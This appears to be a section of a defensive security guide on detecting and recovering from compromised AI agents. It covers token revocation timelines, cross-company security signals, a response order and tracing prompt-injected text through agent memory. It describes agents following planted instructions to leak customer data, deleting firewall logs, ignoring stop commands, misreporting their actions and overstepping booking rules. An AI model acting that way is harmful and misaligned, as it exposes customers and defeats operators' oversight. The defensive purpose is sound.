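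The detection practices include defining what each agent is supposed to do, monitoring four layers (the model, the software around it, called the harness, the computer it runs on and the network), using decoys, and keeping records that agents can't alter. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. The agencies also want operators to test their monitors by attacking them, because a monitor that uses a language model can be deceived by text planted in what it reads.

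The Mitiga executive objects that the four layers leave out identity, including OAuth grants, service principals and API tokens. He also objects that the document's definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which the document treats as instructed by the attacker. His company sells security services to the firms he thinks the document neglects.

The detailed summary in the National Law Review supports him on both points, listing the same four layers and the same exclusion. But the document does address identity. It calls for least-privilege access and for revoking credentials that an agent has accessed, and ExecutiveGov reports that it refers to separate NIST and CISA guidance on protecting identity tokens. The objection is right about what the document tells operators to monitor, but would go too far as a claim about the whole document.

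The omission matters more at the kitchen equipment firm than in a sealed test, where an agent should have few outside accounts. Most of the firm's evidence comes from the database company and the authorization server, and its agents may run on computers the firm can't inspect. The firm should add a fifth layer that records new consents, wider scopes, token requests and where each token is used.

Identity records wouldn't have revealed the leak of customer 27511's address, so the firm still has to compare each message's sender with the record the agent opens. It also has to treat planted instructions as incidents, even though the federal definition excludes them. NIST is considering an update to SP 800-92, its general guide to log management. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the update could cover where an AI system's data came from and what evidence investigators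 need.

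## Cutting off access and recovering after an incident

If someone is misusing the support agent's account, disabling Marta's login may not stop them. She approved the agent's access, but the agent no longer uses her login, and the refresh token she approved may keep working after her login is disabled. Many applications also check access tokens themselves without contacting the server that issued them, so they still accept tokens that have been cancelled. If an outside vendor runs a connector for the agent, the vendor holds its own tokens, which the firm can't delete.

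### What still works after each step

Suppose Marta connects the agent at 14:00 on 2 November 2026. The database company issues an access token that lasts 60 minutes and a refresh token that lasts 90 days. At 14:05 a thief copies both from the agent's server, along with the secret that the agent's software uses to identify itself. The database checks access tokens on its own.

| Time | What the firm does | What the thief can still do |
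|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Disables Marta's login in its own directory | Read records, and get new access tokens until 31 January 2027 |
| 14:15 | Shuts down the agent's server | The same, because he has his own copies |
| 14:20 | Revokes the refresh token at the database company | Read records with an access token he already has, until 15:20 at the latest |
| 15:20 | Nothing | Nothing at the database, but he keeps the records and any passwords he found |

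The thief can keep access for up to an hour after the firm revokes the refresh token, because he can use it just before then to get a new access token. If he is fast, he can copy the whole database in that time. If the firm had only disabled Marta's login, he would have had access for 90 days, or with no fixed end if each use extended the refresh token, as the firm's inventory indicates.

### Revoking a token

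*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling a token. The agent's software proves its identity to the authorization server and sends the token. The server checks that it issued the token to that software, then cancels the token. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

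To cut off a thief's access, the firm should send the server the refresh token to cancel. A server that can cancel access tokens should then also cancel those issued under the same consent. If the firm sends only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token active, and the thief can use it to get another access token.

A success response doesn't prove that the firm revoked the right token, because the server also reports success when the token was already invalid. The firm should therefore check that the application refuses the token it meant to revoke, or it could repeat Cline's mistake of deleting the wrong one.

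Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the request mainly for software that no longer needs its tokens, for example because a user has uninstalled it, and don't present it as a defence against theft. Only the software that received the token can make the request, so the firm can't use it to cancel a token that belongs to an outside connector. The firm may also lose the token it needs to send if it erases the agent's server first. In both cases, it has to cancel the grant through the application's settings or ask the application's owner to do it. Before connecting an agent, the firm should check that an administrator can cancel Marta's grants without her login.

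For a revoked access token to stop working immediately, the database has to check it with the authorization server on every request, which is called token introspection. This adds a request to each lookup, and the agent can't work if the authorization server is down. If the database caches each result for five minutes, a thief may keep access for up to five minutes after the token is revoked.

The alternative is to use tokens that expire sooner. A five-minute access token would reduce the thief's remaining access from an hour to five minutes, but the agent's software would have to renew the token 288 times a day instead of 24.

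The firm's own gateway can also rely on outdated decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026), issued jointly with CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example in which a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps acting on its old permissions, which lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission on every request.

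### Security signals between companies

The database company could cancel Marta's grants sooner if the firm's identity provider told it that she had left. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events that they can report. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. A shortened message about Marta might look like this:

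```json
{
  "iss": "kitchen-firm-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "marta@kitchen.example" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "admin",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Employee left the firm" },
      "event_timestamp": 1793628600
    }
  }
}
```

The message identifies Marta and reports that an administrator ended her session at 14:10, but it doesn't mention the agent. According to the OpenID Foundation, companies that receive such messages "can attenuate access", which leaves the response up to them. If the database company ends only Marta's browser session, the agent's refresh token still works. If it cancels all her grants every time a session ends, the agent will stop even when an administrator ends her session only because she lost a phone. The firm needs to ask each supplier what it does with tokens that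 a user has granted to an agent when it receives such a message.

Few products had demonstrated support by late 2025. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) lists eight implementations in the first test of the final specifications, two of them from the same company. Google Workspace (2025) began a closed beta that September of a feature that lets a signal from another company end a user's session, and Google still labelled it beta in April 2026. CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)* distinguishes Microsoft's own version of continuous access evaluation from the open profile, so products with similar labels may not be able to exchange signals.

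A further specification would set the minimum features products need to work together. It was due for a vote by 10 October 2026, but the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review. The foundation also plans a December test of agents that use MCP across companies. The standards listed in the OpenID Foundation's *Demonstrate MCP-based AI agent security with open identity standards* cover identifying agents and granting them access, but not signals for withdrawing it. For now, the firm will probably have to cancel grants by hand, using its inventory.

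### The order of response

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, but they don't specify an order. The following order suits the first hours, when the firm may not know whether the cause is stolen credentials, planted instructions or an agent that exceeded its authority.

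1. Stop the agent's outgoing calls. The firm can block them at its gateway immediately, while a supplier may take much longer to cancel a token. The block should cover every copy of the agent and any scheduled tasks. Staff should pause the program without deleting it, because its working memory may contain the text that misled it. They shouldn't rely on telling the agent to stop, since a misled agent may ignore them.

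2. Preserve the logs. Staff should export the applications' logs, copy the agent's memory and note the scopes and dates of each grant. A cancelled grant may disappear from the application's list, so they need to do this before revoking it. They should copy the grant details first, which takes minutes, and finish the larger exports after step 3. The agent shouldn't be able to alter these records or help collect them. In another hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to clean up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them.

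3. Revoke the grant at each application. The gateway can't block a thief who uses his own copy of a token, or a connector that uses its own grant. The firm has to cancel access to the database, the inbox and any other connected service separately.

4. Replace every secret the account could read. The firm should follow the rounds it used to calculate reach, starting with the supplier's password and the web shop, and then moving to the payment provider. If it replaced the payment key first, a thief still signed in to the shop could read the new key on the settings page. Staff should also look for keys, grants and mail-forwarding rules that someone added during the incident, such as the credential that METR's attacker left on the server.

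5. Inspect and reset the agent's memory and stored instructions. If the agent restarts with planted text still in its memory, it may repeat the attack with its new credential.

6. Reverse the agent's changes. Staff should use the applications' logs to list them, since the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. If it changed the same record twice, they should undo the later change first. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would also erase today's genuine orders.

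7. Warn connected companies and the owners of other agents. The warning should give the times, the token identifiers and the systems involved. It should go to people, because an agent that reads a copy of the planted text might follow it. The firm should send this warning earlier if another company is still in danger, and data protection law may set a deadline for reporting the leak.

8. Restore the agent with narrower access. The firm could begin by having it write drafts for staff to check, then let it open only the sender's record. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing access and autonomy in stages, but also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can open 40,000 customer records hardly fits that description, so the firm should consider whether it needs direct access to the database at all.

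Some of these steps can be automated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises that automated responses for internet-facing services be approved in advance, narrow and reversible. Blocking the agent at the gateway fits this advice because staff can lift the block in a minute. Revoking a grant is harder to reverse because someone with the right authority has to consent again. The firm could therefore let its monitor block the agent and leave revocations to a person, except perhaps when someone uses a decoy key.

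### Finding and removing planted text

An agent's memory can include more than its saved notes. Planted text may remain in any of these places:

| Where the text is | How to clean it |
|---|---|
| Notes saved from earlier tasks | Remove notes that came from the planted text |
| Standing instructions and project files such as AGENTS.md | Restore the approved version |
| Tool descriptions from a connector | Compare them with the approved fingerprints |
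| Delivery notes in customer records | Correct them in the database |
| A search index | Rebuild it after cleaning the documents it copies |
| Scheduled tasks | Delete any that nobody approved |

Deleting the planted message isn't enough if the agent has summarised it in a note and used that note in other tasks. The firm can trace the affected notes in rounds. It first finds every note written by a task that read the message, then adds the notes written by tasks that loaded any of those. It repeats the second step with the newly added notes until a round adds nothing new.

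Suppose task 5107 read message M-7731 and saved a note about the false complaints procedure. Eight later tasks loaded that note and wrote three new notes. Two more tasks loaded one of the new notes but saved nothing. The firm should remove all four notes and review what all 11 tasks did, because any of them may have sent another customer's details to a stranger.

This works only if the log records which notes each task loaded and saved. Otherwise, the firm can restore a copy of the memory from before the message arrived, though it will lose legitimate notes written since. If nobody knows when the planted text arrived, the safest choice is to start with an empty memory and the approved instructions. The agent shouldn't clean its own memory, because it would have to read the planted text again.

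The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping versions of an agent so that its operator can return it to known-good behaviour. Those versions need to include the agent's memory, because restoring the model and its instructions won't remove a note stored in a separate database.

### Adjusting the order to the cause

Once the firm knows what went wrong, it can change the order.

| Cause | Do first | Then | What a new credential does |
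|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Revoke the grant | Replace other secrets the thief could read, and remove any credentials he added | Shuts him out if the firm has also fixed the way he got the old one |
| Planted instructions | Stop the agent's calls and save its memory | Remove the text and limit what a similar message could make the agent do | Nothing, unless the agent revealed the old credential |
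| Agent that overstepped | Stop its calls and reverse urgent changes | Correct the permission or instruction that allowed the action | Nothing, unless the agent used a credential that wasn't its own |

If an agent's credential is stolen, blocking the agent at the gateway does little, because the thief can use the credential to connect to the database directly. The agent may be able to resume running as soon as it has a new credential, but only if the thief couldn't write to its memory or instructions.

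If planted instructions caused the incident, the firm may still need to replace secrets the agent could read. It should look in particular for any that appeared in messages or requests the agent sent.

When an agent exceeds its authority, it may harm someone who needs a quick remedy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The gym would need to restore that customer's place before the class. Replacing the assistant's credential would still have let it do the same thing again.

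### Retiring accounts

The firm can prevent some incidents by closing accounts it no longer needs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends temporary credentials that expire when a job is complete, and time limits on any authority one agent passes to another. It also recommends regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on the list.

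For an agent that works every day, the firm could make each grant expire after 90 days unless its owner renews it. If someone abandons an agent at a random point in that period, its access will last another 45 days on average. The firm should remind the owner and a deputy two weeks before the deadline, or the support inbox may stop working while the owner is on holiday. Before renewing a grant, the owner should check that the agent still needs each scope, since an automatic extension would also renew access that the agent no longer needs.

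*Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, by Apostolu, argues that every agent's record should include a review or expiry date. Apostolu works for Okta, which sells software for managing these records, but a date kept in a spreadsheet would be just as useful.

When Marta leaves, the agent still relies on the access she granted, even if the inventory lists a new owner. Her successor should first decide whether the firm still needs the agent. If it does, the firm should connect it through its own account or a new grant, check that it works, and then cancel Marta's grant. The old and new access will both work briefly during the change, so someone needs to confirm that the database rejects the old token before closing the task.

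South recommends managing agents centrally with SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts in several applications from one directory. A firm that does this should test whether removing an agent's account also cancels its OAuth tokens.

A grant that looks unused may still be needed, since a year-end reporting agent may be idle for 11 months. If nobody can explain what an agent does, the firm can suspend its access for a month and see whether anyone complains. If nobody complains, the firm should cancel the grants at every application, delete the agent's keys and scheduled tasks, and ask any connector vendor to delete its copies. It should keep the inventory entry for as long as it keeps the agent's access logs.
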